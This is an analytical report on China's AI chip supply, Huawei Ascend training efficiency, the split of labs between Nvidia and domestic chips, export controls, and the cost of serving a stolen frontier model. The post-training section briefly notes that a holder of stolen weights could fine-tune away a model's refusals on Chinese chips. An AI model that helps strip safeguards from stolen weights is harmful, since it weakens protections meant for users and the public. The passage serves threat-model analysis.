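### What the others add to Huawei's total

By IDC's count, companies other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped 758,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026. Some came from AMD, which shipped 160,000 chips to China in 2025. If AMD keeps that pace and the second half matches the first, Chinese makers other than Huawei will ship about 1.4 million chips in 2026, nearly as many as the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects.

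Computing power is harder to estimate, and there are three rough ways to do it.

| Method | Others' 2026 output in H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 880,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei makes 80% of Chinese AI computing power | 220,000 | 25% |
| 1.4 million chips, each as fast as an Nvidia A100 (about 0.3 of an H100) | 430,000 | 49% |
| Morgan Stanley's 62% market share for Huawei | 540,000 | 61% |

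The first figure seems low. It implies that the average chip is worth only about 0.16 of an H100, or half an A100, although Cambricon charges nearly as much for its chips as Huawei did for the 950PR at the start of the year. The second is probably too high, because many of the chips must be weaker than Cambricon's. MetaX, for example, had revenue of 1.64 billion yuan in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI三巨頭去年業績揭曉* (2026), or roughly 25,000 yuan per chip shipped. Morgan Stanley's share may measure money rather than computing power, and it dates from May. A figure between 300,000 and 400,000 seems reasonable, which would add 35% to 45% to Huawei's output.

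The other chips probably add less for decode, because they have so little HBM. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei holds 80% of the foreign HBM stockpile, which leaves about 2.6 million stacks for everyone else. Divided among the 700,000 to 830,000 chips the other makers shipped in 2025, that is only 50 to 60 GB each, less than half of a 910C's memory, even if none was saved for 2026. Either many of these chips have small memories or use slower kinds, or their makers had HBM that the model doesn't count. Chips with 50 GB each can still serve a large model in a big group, but holding the same weights would take more than twice as many of them as 910Cs.

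### Competition for memory and wafers

New Chinese HBM won't help companies other than Huawei much in 2026. If they get a quarter of CXMT's output, as Epoch AI assumes, that would supply about 70,000 chips with 96 GB each. Cambricon and T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E, according to TrendForce. If they adopt it, they will compete with Huawei, which needs the same stacks for its 950DT. Their chips add to China's total only when they use another kind of memory or foreign HBM that Huawei would not have found. Foreign supply was already slow before the shortage worsened. According to 陳's *中國國產AI晶片爆發！寒武紀、海光瘋狂囤貨 備戰全球供應鏈大動盪*, MetaX said in 2025 that buying HBM took up to half a year, and HBM made up 64% of the value of its raw materials.

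Cambricon's third-quarter revenue doubled to 3.53 billion yuan, but analysts had expected about 6.26 billion. Lianhe Zaobao, citing Bloomberg, blamed the shortfall on limited manufacturing capacity and the memory shortage. Cloud companies told Caixin that all the Chinese AI chipmakers suffer from too little capacity and low yields.

That is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC has plenty of advanced wafers. If each of the others' 1.4 million chips needed as much silicon as a 950 and had the same yield, they would take about 9% of SMIC's advanced capacity, on top of Huawei's 7%. Perhaps SMIC's output is lower than the estimate, or its yields are worse for smaller customers. The complaints may also be about packaging, or Huawei and the phone makers may be ahead in the queue.

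Huawei's rivals are building up inventory. Cambricon's reached 11.7 billion yuan at the end of September, up 41% in three months (郑, 2026, *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*). That is more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Hygon's inventory rose 39% between December and September, to 8.9 billion yuan (City News Service, *Hygon Posts 38% Surge in Q3 Profit on Domestic Chip Demand*). At Cambricon's average cost per chip in 2025, about 25,000 yuan, its inventory would be enough for about 470,000 chips. The true number must be lower because memory now costs much more, but the company seems to have parts for far more chips than it has finished.

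Cambricon aims for at least 100 billion yuan of revenue in total from 2026 through 2028, including 13.5 billion planned for 2026. Earning the rest in 2027 and 2028 would require selling about 1.4 million chips at the current average price, or fewer if the 690 sells for much more. Investors have circulated a figure of a million chips for 2027 alone. According to ITHome, Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, said in October that the company had never given anyone such a number.

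## Training a frontier model on Chinese chips

Chips from different makers do not work well together, so a lab that wants to pre-train a frontier model on Chinese hardware needs tens of thousands of one kind, probably Huawei's Ascends. Huawei and Meituan have each completed a training run of about 10²⁵ operations without Nvidia chips. But Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Ascends, compared with three to five in serving. Nvidia's lead in training would not matter to a country that stole a model until it wanted to train a better one.

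### Where the eight-to-ten ratio comes from

The length of a training run depends on five numbers:

training time = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × productive share)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the model's own calculations use while the training run is going. The productive share is the fraction of calendar time in which the run moves forward rather than restarting or repeating lost work.

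Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could finish a pre-training run of Kimi K3's size in about five days, while 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49, nearly ten times as long. Part of the gap is arithmetic speed, as a Blackwell chip is 4.5 to 5.1 times as fast as a 950DT in 16-bit formats. The remaining factor of two comes from lost time. The 49-day estimate is consistent with a 950DT that has a 16-bit peak of 0.5 PFLOPS, 30% utilisation and a productive share of 75%, and so delivers 22.5% of its peak over the whole run. The five-day estimate implies that a GB300 delivers roughly 45%.

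In decode, much of Nvidia's computing advantage goes unused because the chips wait for memory, where Nvidia leads by only two to one. For *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 model designs on Ascend chips and found that computation mostly limits training while memory access mostly limits inference.

A ratio of eight to ten seems too high for the older 910C. A Blackwell chip has only about three times the 910C's 16-bit speed, so the same factor of two for lost time would give a ratio of about six. The higher ratio would make sense if the Nvidia cluster trained in FP8, which the 910C lacks. FP8 might nearly halve training time on the 950DT, which supports it, but it would speed up a GB300 by about as much.

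### Why the chips sit idle

Most of the public evidence on utilisation comes from two Huawei papers published in spring 2025. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model, which uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reached 52% utilisation. Huawei reached only 30% with Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 chips. Cunningham's estimates use the 30% figure, which is more relevant because nearly all the largest Chinese models now use the mixture-of-experts design.

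Huawei divided the larger model's 61 layers into 16 stages, each on different chips, and spread each layer's experts over 32 chips. One full set of experts therefore took up 512 chips, and about a dozen sets trained side by side on different text. This arrangement lost time because chips had to wait for one another in several ways.

- **Stages.** The last stage has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. This left chips idle 19% of the time. Giving each chip two smaller groups of layers instead of one cut that to 10.5%.
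- **Exchanges between servers.** In the dense run, chips in different servers communicated at 200 gigabits a second, or 25 GB/s, about a sixteenth of the link speed in Huawei's newer CloudMatrix. For the mixture-of-experts model, engineers moved most of the traffic inside servers and overlapped the rest with computation.
- **Popular experts.** Uneven traffic between experts delays training as it does serving. Some developers cap the number of tokens an expert accepts and let the rest skip it. When Huawei tried this with a cap of 1.5 times the average load, about 8% of tokens skipped an expert and the model learned less well. It kept every token and moved experts between chips instead.

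Before these changes, utilisation was 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. The company that makes the chips did a great deal of engineering to raise it to 30%, and an ordinary lab might do worse. Newer supernodes should help because they connect many more chips with fast links.

Huawei measured all of this itself, and some of its test scores look odd. In its comparison of the dense Pangu Ultra with DeepSeek-V3 on two reading tests, Pangu Ultra scored 97% to DeepSeek-V3's 51% on RACE-High, but 61% to DeepSeek-V3's 89% on DROP. The scoring or the training data may have favoured one of the models. The training speeds are more believable than the claims about quality, because Huawei had less reason to publish a figure as low as 30%.

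### Failures and restarts

Large clusters lose more time to breakdowns because one failed chip can stop all the others. If each chip, with its share of the cables and servers, failed once every five years, a cluster of 50,000 would stop about every 53 minutes. The run would be productive about 70% of the time if restarting and repeating lost work took 15 minutes each time, and just over 40% if it took half an hour. Cunningham's range for LongCat is 40% to 75%.

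If a lab trains on weaker chips and needs ten times as many for the same job, it can expect about ten times as many chip failures over the same period, unless each chip is more reliable.

Other failures corrupt the run without stopping it. A faulty memory cell can flip a bit and change a number, and the error may spread through the weights before anyone notices. Engineers look for such errors by repeating a calculation and comparing the results, but this works only if the chips always add numbers in the same order, because rounding makes the sum depend on the order. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account of its training run, lists fixed-order addition and detection of flipped bits among Meituan's safeguards.

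### DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, technical problems persisted even after Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference, and the model missed its planned release in May. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weak software.

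Huawei published its two Pangu papers that same spring. Its chips could evidently train a large model that Huawei's own staff had designed to suit them, yet one of China's best labs could not get them to work for its own model. The R2 report is better evidence about the hardware and software of early 2025 than about the 950 series, but it still describes the best-known case of a leading lab attempting a major training run on Ascend.

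### Meituan's LongCat 2.0

Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. *LongCat-2.0*, the page that accompanies the weights, says the company trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", without rolling back to an earlier saved version. The launch post says the training used over 50,000 chips.

By the formula given earlier, the LongCat run took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. This was not a record for Chinese chips, since the same formula gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ for Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained more than a year earlier on a sixth as many chips. LongCat differed in using a larger cluster and in coming from a developer that does not make chips.

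Meituan has not named the chipmaker, and Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, points out that the launch post never calls the chips Chinese. But The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* quotes the company as saying it can now train large models on "domestic computing clusters". According to Tabbit, Meituan's technical blog acknowledges HCCL, Huawei's communication library, which suggests the chips are Huawei's Ascend.

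Which Ascend chip Meituan used is less clear. Meituan said that each accelerator had much less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that this rules out the 910C, which has 128 GB, and suggests the 64 GB 910B or something similar. However, a 910C contains two processor dies, and if Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, each accelerator would have 64 GB. Meituan also says its superpods have up to 48 machines. With eight chips per machine, a full superpod would have 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses 910Cs. The 910C therefore seems at least as likely as the 910B. If Meituan did count dies, its 50,000 accelerators would be about 25,000 910Cs.

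Memory was the main bottleneck, according to Meituan. Serving a model requires memory for the weights and the KV cache. Training also requires memory for the results of the forward pass, which the chip needs again for the backward pass, and for running records used to decide how far to adjust each weight. With Adam, a common training method, the weights, gradients and records take about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 26 TB for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 TB for the weights when serving it at 8 bits. Chips with less memory force a lab to spread each copy of the model over more chips, which increases traffic between them. Meituan saved memory by using Muon instead of Adam and by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later, which takes extra computation.

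Meituan has not published the run's exact duration or chip utilisation, so its efficiency is unclear. Cunningham estimates 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips, assuming Huawei's 30% utilisation. As a rough check, the chips that trained Pangu Ultra MoE each processed about 240 tokens a second, and at that speed 50,000 chips would also need about 33 days for 35 trillion tokens. Meituan's figure of "millions of accelerator-days" suggests at least two million, or 40 days, and the run took more than a month according to Tabbit's summary. It could have taken well over 40 days.

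The reliability figures are also unclear. Cunningham attributes a 70% fall in daily failures to Huawei, while Tabbit lists a similar fall among Meituan's results. Unless we know how often the chips failed before, neither figure helps much in comparing their reliability with that of Nvidia's chips.

The resulting model, LongCat, is good but not among the best. Meituan reports that it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan measured LongCat's score itself and took the others from their developers' reports. According to Cunningham, independent benchmarks put LongCat around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can finish a large training run on non-Nvidia chips, but not whether one can reach the frontier that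 way.

### How long a run of Kimi K3's size would take

Kimi K3 is a better test of what training a frontier model requires, since Western commentators have described it as frontier-class. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained K3 on, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, the formula then gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham's article gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ and uses that figure to estimate that the run would take 49 days on 50,000 950DTs. With 2.2 × 10²⁵, it would take about 45 days.

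The article gives a range of 33 to 146 days, depending on utilisation and lost time. The combinations below reproduce both ends of that range, using a 16-bit peak of 0.5 PFLOPS for the 950DT.

| Utilisation | Productive share | Days at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | Days at 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 75% | 33 | 30 |
| 30% | 75% | 49 | 45 |
| 30% | 40% | 93 | 84 |
| 19% | 40% | 146 | 133 |

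The last row uses roughly the utilisation Huawei had before it tuned Pangu Ultra MoE, and even that run would finish in under five months. Doubling the amount of training text would double the time.

Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of all the computing, because a lab first trains many smaller models to test designs and data, and afterwards does long-context training and post-training. If the share is a fifth, a 45-day final run on 50,000 chips implies about seven and a half months of computing on those chips, so he estimates that a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class for much of a year. At the September price, 50,000 950DTs would cost about $1.9 billion, before networking and buildings.

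That many chips would be 16% to 31% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A national programme could claim that share, but it would leave fewer chips for serving. A country that already held stolen weights would have to choose between running the model more widely and training a successor.

### Post-training, and what Ascend did for DeepSeek V4

Post-training is much easier to move to Chinese chips, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning resembles serving. Grading a model's answers with another model and producing synthetic examples for later training are also inference. Only weight updates and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, need a tightly connected cluster.

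Even that part now works on Ascend, at least on a modest scale. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen had post-trained DeepSeek V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. They adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, whereas many methods that need less compute adjust only a small added set. The claim comes from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which did not say how long the training took or how much the model improved. A thousand 910Cs have 128 TB of memory, so the 26 TB in the earlier example would fit easily.

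Someone holding a stolen model could therefore adapt it to Chinese-language work, remove its refusals or teach it a specialised task on chips that China already makes. A lab that already has a base model could also distil a stronger model into it without a new pre-training run.

None of this shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips. After V4's release in April 2026, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the model's training. According to Cunningham, Huawei did not specify the stage in its statement. Post-training on DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would be enough to explain the Reuters report.

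### The plan for DeepSeek V5

DeepSeek may try again with its next model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a 3 November report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. The newspaper's industry sources said that Ascend chips had so far mainly run DeepSeek's finished models. According to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026), the Ascend 950 would be the "core" training hardware, which leaves room for Nvidia chips in some of the work.

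This is a press report of a plan, and there is little public evidence of tests. The closest evidence is the set of Ascend libraries that DeepSeek released in September. DeepGEMM-Ascend would be useful for training because matrix multiplication takes up most of the arithmetic. But its near-peak speed on the 950DT was measured on the multiplication alone, and excludes time spent waiting for other chips or recovering from failures, which accounts for most of the time lost in Huawei's own runs.

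V5 would still have a better chance than R2 did. The 950 series supports FP8, the format DeepSeek trains in, and DeepSeek has spent much of 2026 writing software for it. Supply may be the harder problem, because 950DTs are likely to stay scarce well into 2027. If DeepSeek used 50,000 of the 160,000 it reportedly plans to install mainly for inference, it could complete a training run of K3's size in seven weeks, but that site would lose almost a third of its serving capacity during the run.

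### How this compares with American training runs

American labs do not publish how much computing they used to train their current models, so any comparison is rough. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and many people have since used that number as the threshold for frontier training. By the formula, K3's training comes to about a fifth of that. Under Cunningham's assumptions, 50,000 950DTs would take about 200 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 50,000 GB300s would take about three weeks.

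Epoch AI says that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. An American lab running 50,000 GB300s for 90 days could do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. To match that in the same time, a Chinese lab would need about 490,000 950DTs, one and a half times as many as Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

With equal numbers of chips, the Ascend cluster does about a tenth of the work. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate McGuire cites, a tenfold gap equals about a year and a half of growth. A lab could narrow the gap by using more chips, but Chinese labs already have fewer.

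Computing is only part of what makes a model strong, as K3 shows. Sparse designs get more out of each operation, and better data and distillation can make up for a smaller training run. But American labs can use the same efficient designs with more computing, and they have no stronger foreign model to distil. Chinese labs that rely on these methods can stay fairly close behind American labs, but it is much less clear that they could overtake them using only domestic chips.

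### What evidence would settle the question

The clearest evidence that Chinese chips can train a frontier model would be a frontier-class model pre-trained entirely on them, with enough published detail for others to check. The developer should report the make and number of chips, the dates, the amount of training text, the utilisation and the failures, and release copies of the model saved at intervals from the start of the run. Those copies would help rule out pre-training on Nvidia chips with a move to Ascend only for the final stages.

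An outside group could then rent a smaller Ascend cluster, load one of the saved copies and repeat a few hundred training steps. If the training speed and the model's errors matched the published record, the claim would be hard to dismiss. Other testers would need to compare the finished model with the best American models of the same month, using questions its developer had not seen.

LongCat meets only part of this standard. Anyone can download and test its weights, but Nugraha notes that Meituan has published a launch post and no technical paper. *Pangu Ultra* and *Pangu Ultra MoE* describe the training systems in far more detail, but both papers come from Huawei, which sells the chips, and neither model would be close to the frontier now.

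DeepSeek V5 could come closest if the reported plan holds, since DeepSeek normally releases its weights and explains its methods. A frontier-class V5 with a documented Ascend pre-training run would be strong evidence that export controls no longer stop China from making its own successor to a stolen model. A delay would be harder to interpret, because late 950DT deliveries could cause one as easily as a repeat of the R2 trouble.

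## Nvidia chips for training, Chinese chips for serving

Until Ascends can reliably pre-train a frontier model, a Chinese lab that has both kinds of chip does best to pre-train on Nvidia hardware and serve users on domestic chips. Ascends can also do much of the post-training. Several Chinese companies seem to divide their computing roughly this way. Serving users on domestic chips speeds up development of the next model even if the lab trains it without Chinese chips, because it frees Nvidia chips for training.

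### Which companies split their fleets

DeepSeek offers the best evidence of this split. In December 2025 The Information reported that the company was developing its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers had the chips installed in data centres abroad, passed an inspection, then took them apart and shipped them to China. By July 2026 DeepSeek reportedly had its 16,000 Huawei chips, and by December it was serving V4.1 Flash on 950DTs.

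The much larger figure of 160,000 chips comes from a Bloomberg report in September that cited unnamed people. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) and Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* both repeat that report without independently confirming it. Outlook Business adds that DeepSeek meant to run models on the chips and had no plan at the time to train on them. Huawei might make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026, so delivery could take more than a year, and the 160,000 is best treated as a target.

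DeepSeek's plans may have changed. In October, udn's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」* reported that DeepSeek was testing the 950DT for pre-training, and that Huawei would give it most of the output of the next chip, the 960DT, for training and serving.

ByteDance has Nvidia chips abroad and Chinese chips in China. In March it was planning to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The chips were for research outside China and for customers worldwide, so ByteDance does some of its serving on Nvidia chips too. Inside China, it reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, in addition to those it gets from Huawei and Cambricon (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*).

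Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced AI chips in South-east Asia from Oracle for about $7 billion over five years. It wants them to develop models and agents, according to a Financial Times report cited by Huxiu. Tencent's largest domestic supplier is Huawei. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad in 2027, while its own T-Head unit supplies chips at home. Alibaba also has five data centres in Malaysia, but Huxiu cautions that this doesn't show how many GPUs they hold or whether they train Qwen.

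All three companies placed bulk orders for Huawei's new chip in the spring, hundreds of thousands in total, as DeepSeek prepared to release V4 (Liu, in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*). The timing suggests they wanted the chips largely for serving.

Moonshot fits the pattern least. It rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, and a person familiar with the company told Reuters that capacity inside China could not replace those providers (The Business Times). There is little public evidence that it serves Kimi on Chinese chips. In November it was planning to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, which would reverse the usual division.

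Zhipu has completed a data centre designed for Chinese processors and has revenue-sharing agreements with overseas cloud companies, according to Outlook Business. Demand for its GLM-5 model was so high that the company temporarily ran out of computing capacity, Huxiu reports. One source told Reuters that the new American restrictions on overseas computing could push the launch of GLM-5.5 into 2027, so Zhipu probably needs Nvidia chips abroad to finish training it.

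Most of this evidence concerns what companies buy or rent, not which chips answer their users.

### Market shares

Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives IDC's shares of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%, followed by T-Head with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* puts Nvidia's share for all of 2025 at 55%, but warns against reading the difference as an annual change because the periods differ in length.

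Other estimates of Nvidia's share are far lower. According to Huxiu, the broker Bernstein expects Nvidia to have about 8% of the market in 2026 and Huawei more than 50%. The Next Web wrote in May that Nvidia's share had "effectively collapsed to zero". IDC counted chips over six months, whereas forecasts like Bernstein's may measure revenue over the whole year. IDC also did not say which Nvidia chips it included, or whether any were smuggled.

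More importantly, IDC counts only shipments to China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent's 100,000 and ByteDance's 36,000 together equal a fifth of the 678,000 chips Nvidia shipped to China in those six months. Chinese labs therefore depend on American chips more than the 34% suggests, especially for training.

### Pressure from Beijing and Washington

Beijing requires companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to Baptista and Pan. Local governments add to demand for domestic chips. Guangdong province wants more than 1,000 exaFLOPS (1 million petaFLOPS) of computing by 2028, measured in FP16, according to a Goldman Sachs note cited in Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Reaching that with 950DTs alone would take about 2 million of them, over six times as many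 as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Pressure to buy domestic chips hurts a lab less when it serves models than when it trains them. For example, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Ascend chips, but it had to return to Nvidia.

US policy is now pushing in the same direction. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the computing power that overseas data centres can provide remotely to Chinese companies. Under guidance from 1 December, some operators that already provide this computing power need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA.

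Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, including Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, but none of the three has settled on an amount. The Straits Times' sources said domestic factories could not keep up with demand. TSMC has also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers. If a company replaces rented Nvidia chips with a smaller amount of domestic computing capacity, it may have to train less, serve less or train on Chinese chips.

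### What a serving chip is worth to training

DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends can do the serving work of about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells, at four Ascends to one Blackwell. If DeepSeek had been using those Blackwells for serving, it can now train on them instead. Cunningham estimates that 4,000 GB300s would complete a pre-training run of Kimi K3's size in about 62 days, and that 16,000 Ascends would take about 153 days. Using the Ascends for serving therefore helps training more than training on them would.

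This works because Nvidia's lead is larger in training than in serving. In training, one Nvidia chip does the work of eight to ten Ascends. The gain depends on how well the Ascends serve the particular model.

| Ascends per Nvidia chip in serving | Nvidia chips that 16,000 Ascends release | Ascends needed to do the same training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 (DeepSeek's revenue per chip) | 5,900 | 47,000–59,000 |
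| 3.3 (top of Cunningham's range) | 4,800 | 39,000–48,000 |
| 4 (Liang's rule) | 4,000 | 32,000–40,000 |
| 10 (a poorly ported model) | 1,600 | 13,000–16,000 |

In the last row, training on Nvidia chips and serving on Chinese ones gains the lab nothing, so it might as well train on its Ascends too, if it could keep a training run going on them.

Moving serving to Chinese chips frees only the Nvidia chips that a lab was using for serving. If a lab has 10,000 Blackwells and uses 4,000 of them to answer users, moving that traffic to 16,000 Ascends would cut a K3-sized training run from about 42 days to 25. Another 16,000 Ascends would let the lab serve more people but would not shorten the run further. DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 Ascends has the same limit. At four Ascends per Blackwell, they equal 40,000 Blackwells, but DeepSeek may never have had that many serving users.

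The Nvidia chips freed from serving also have to be suitable for training. An H20 adds little because Nvidia sharply cut its arithmetic speed, and servers scattered across several cities can't train one model efficiently. Chips in Malaysia that serve foreign customers are harder to free up because Huawei exports few Ascend chips to replace them.

### What the split costs

A lab that can get both chips doesn't save money by serving on Ascends instead of Blackwells. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that collected reactions to DeepSeek's December figures, repeats one estimate based on prices of $37,500 for an Ascend 950DT and $50,000 for a Blackwell. DeepSeek reports revenue of $17.60 an hour from a 950DT and $47.50 from a Blackwell, so at those prices each dollar spent on Blackwells earns about twice as much. Labs split their fleets because they can't get enough Nvidia chips.

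Serving on Ascends can still be profitable. Freedom Bunker cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that DeepSeek could earn a gross margin of about 80% serving V4.1 Flash on 950DTs. The bank thinks DeepSeek pays less for the chips than other labs do. It puts the inference margins of Zhipu and MiniMax at about 30%. It also says that large-scale pre-training still needs advanced chips overseas.

A lab that uses two kinds of chip must maintain two sets of software. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for CANN. The Ascend libraries DeepSeek released in September match its Nvidia libraries one for one. When its engineers change how a model works, they may have to write and test the change twice. TileLang saves some of this work, and udn reports that every TileLang operation DeepSeek uses in training now has a fast Ascend version.

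The software cost matters much less for a big fleet. If fifty engineers at $200,000 a year kept the second set of software working, the cost would be about $625 per chip a year for 16,000 Ascends, but $20,000 for a ministry with 500.

Models also have to suit both kinds of chip. A lab that trains in NVFP4, for instance, has to convert the model before serving it on Ascends. The number of experts must also divide sensibly among chip groups of different sizes.

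Reinforcement learning is the hardest work to divide between the two kinds of chip. If Ascends generate the answers and Nvidia chips update the weights, the developer has to send the new weights back to the Ascends regularly. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, this takes about two minutes over a 100-gigabit link and 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. The delay matters more if the Nvidia chips are in Malaysia and the Ascends in China. The two kinds of chip also round numbers slightly differently, so they may calculate different probabilities for the same answer. Many training methods use that probability, and a large enough difference can make training unstable.

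Spare chips add a smaller cost. If 5% of chips failed beyond repair each year, a lab with 16,000 Ascends and 4,000 Blackwells would need 800 new Ascends and 200 new Blackwells a year, and neither kind could replace the other in the same group. Because some 950DT orders take until the second half of 2027, the lab might have to keep a year's supply of spare Ascends in stock. Owners of smuggled Blackwells can't count on Nvidia to replace them.

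### How a stolen model would fit

A Chinese operator would probably run a stolen model inside China. Foreign staff might discover the weights in a rented data centre in Malaysia, and the American government now decides whether many such services may continue. Renting Nvidia chips abroad would therefore be of little use, and the operator would have to use Chinese chips or Nvidia chips already in China.

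If Huawei could supply every buyer, the operator could order more Ascends and serve the model without taking Nvidia chips from anyone's next training run. But Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that the company did not have enough capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China" (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The shortage already raises prices for customers. In the spring DeepSeek said the price of V4 Pro could fall materially once Huawei delivered the Ascend 950 in large numbers, according to index.vn. While the shortage lasts, a stolen model would compete with commercial traffic for chips.

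If the government took 16,000 Ascends from a lab that served its own models on them, the lab could keep its customers by moving Nvidia chips from training to serving. It would need about 4,800 of them at 3.3 Ascends per Nvidia chip, the top of Cunningham's range for serving. If the lab had been training on 10,000 Blackwells, a K3-sized run would then take 48 days instead of 25.

The government could run the stolen model with less disruption on Nvidia chips. If the port to Ascend reached only a third of the speed of tuned software, about 1,600 Blackwells could do the work of the 16,000 Ascends. Taking those 1,600 from the training cluster would lengthen the run to only 30 days. While Ascends are scarce and the port is poor, it makes more sense to keep the Ascends for the Chinese models that suit them and run the stolen model on a small share of the Nvidia chips. This advantage would gradually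 disappear as the Ascend software improved.

The lab could instead turn customers away and continue training as planned. If each of the 16,000 chips would have earned DeepSeek's published $17.60 an hour, the lab would lose about $6.8 million in revenue a day. This estimate is probably too high for a whole fleet, since few chips are busy all the time.

Stealing a model also saves time on Nvidia chips, because nobody in China has to pre-train an equivalent. Cunningham estimates that the final run for a model of K3's size takes about 250,000 GB300-days. Serving the stolen model on 1,600 Blackwells would use up that saving in about five months. If the final run is a fifth of the computing a lab uses to develop a new model, the saving would last just over two years, though the model would be long out of date by then.

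## Whether to sell China chips suited to inference: the H20 and the H200

A stolen model built for Nvidia chips needs little porting to run on other Nvidia chips, so it matters how many China can buy legally. The argument centers on the H20, which Nvidia designed in 2023 to fit under the American limits, and the more powerful H200, which the Trump administration approved in December 2025 for sale to China. Both have more memory bandwidth than the H100. But Beijing has kept most of the H200s out of the mainland, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

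### How a limit on arithmetic produced the H20

The first American controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips and kept selling to China. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and measured only arithmetic performance. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

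Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. So do some slower chips with high performance for their die area, which stops buyers from getting round the limit with many small chips. The density threshold is 1.6 TPP per square millimetre for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and 3.2 for those with at least 1,600. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so the 3.2 threshold applies. Nvidia kept the H100's 814 mm² die but disabled most of its arithmetic units, which gives a density of 2.9. A chip with the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 mm² would have needed a licence.

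The H100's package has room for six stacks of HBM but uses five. Because the rule did not limit memory, Nvidia used all six on the H20. The table compares the chips on the earlier example, a model that uses 48 billion parameters per token at 8 bits each. The H200 figures come from Nvidia, and the H20 figures come from SemiAnalysis, which published them in late 2023.

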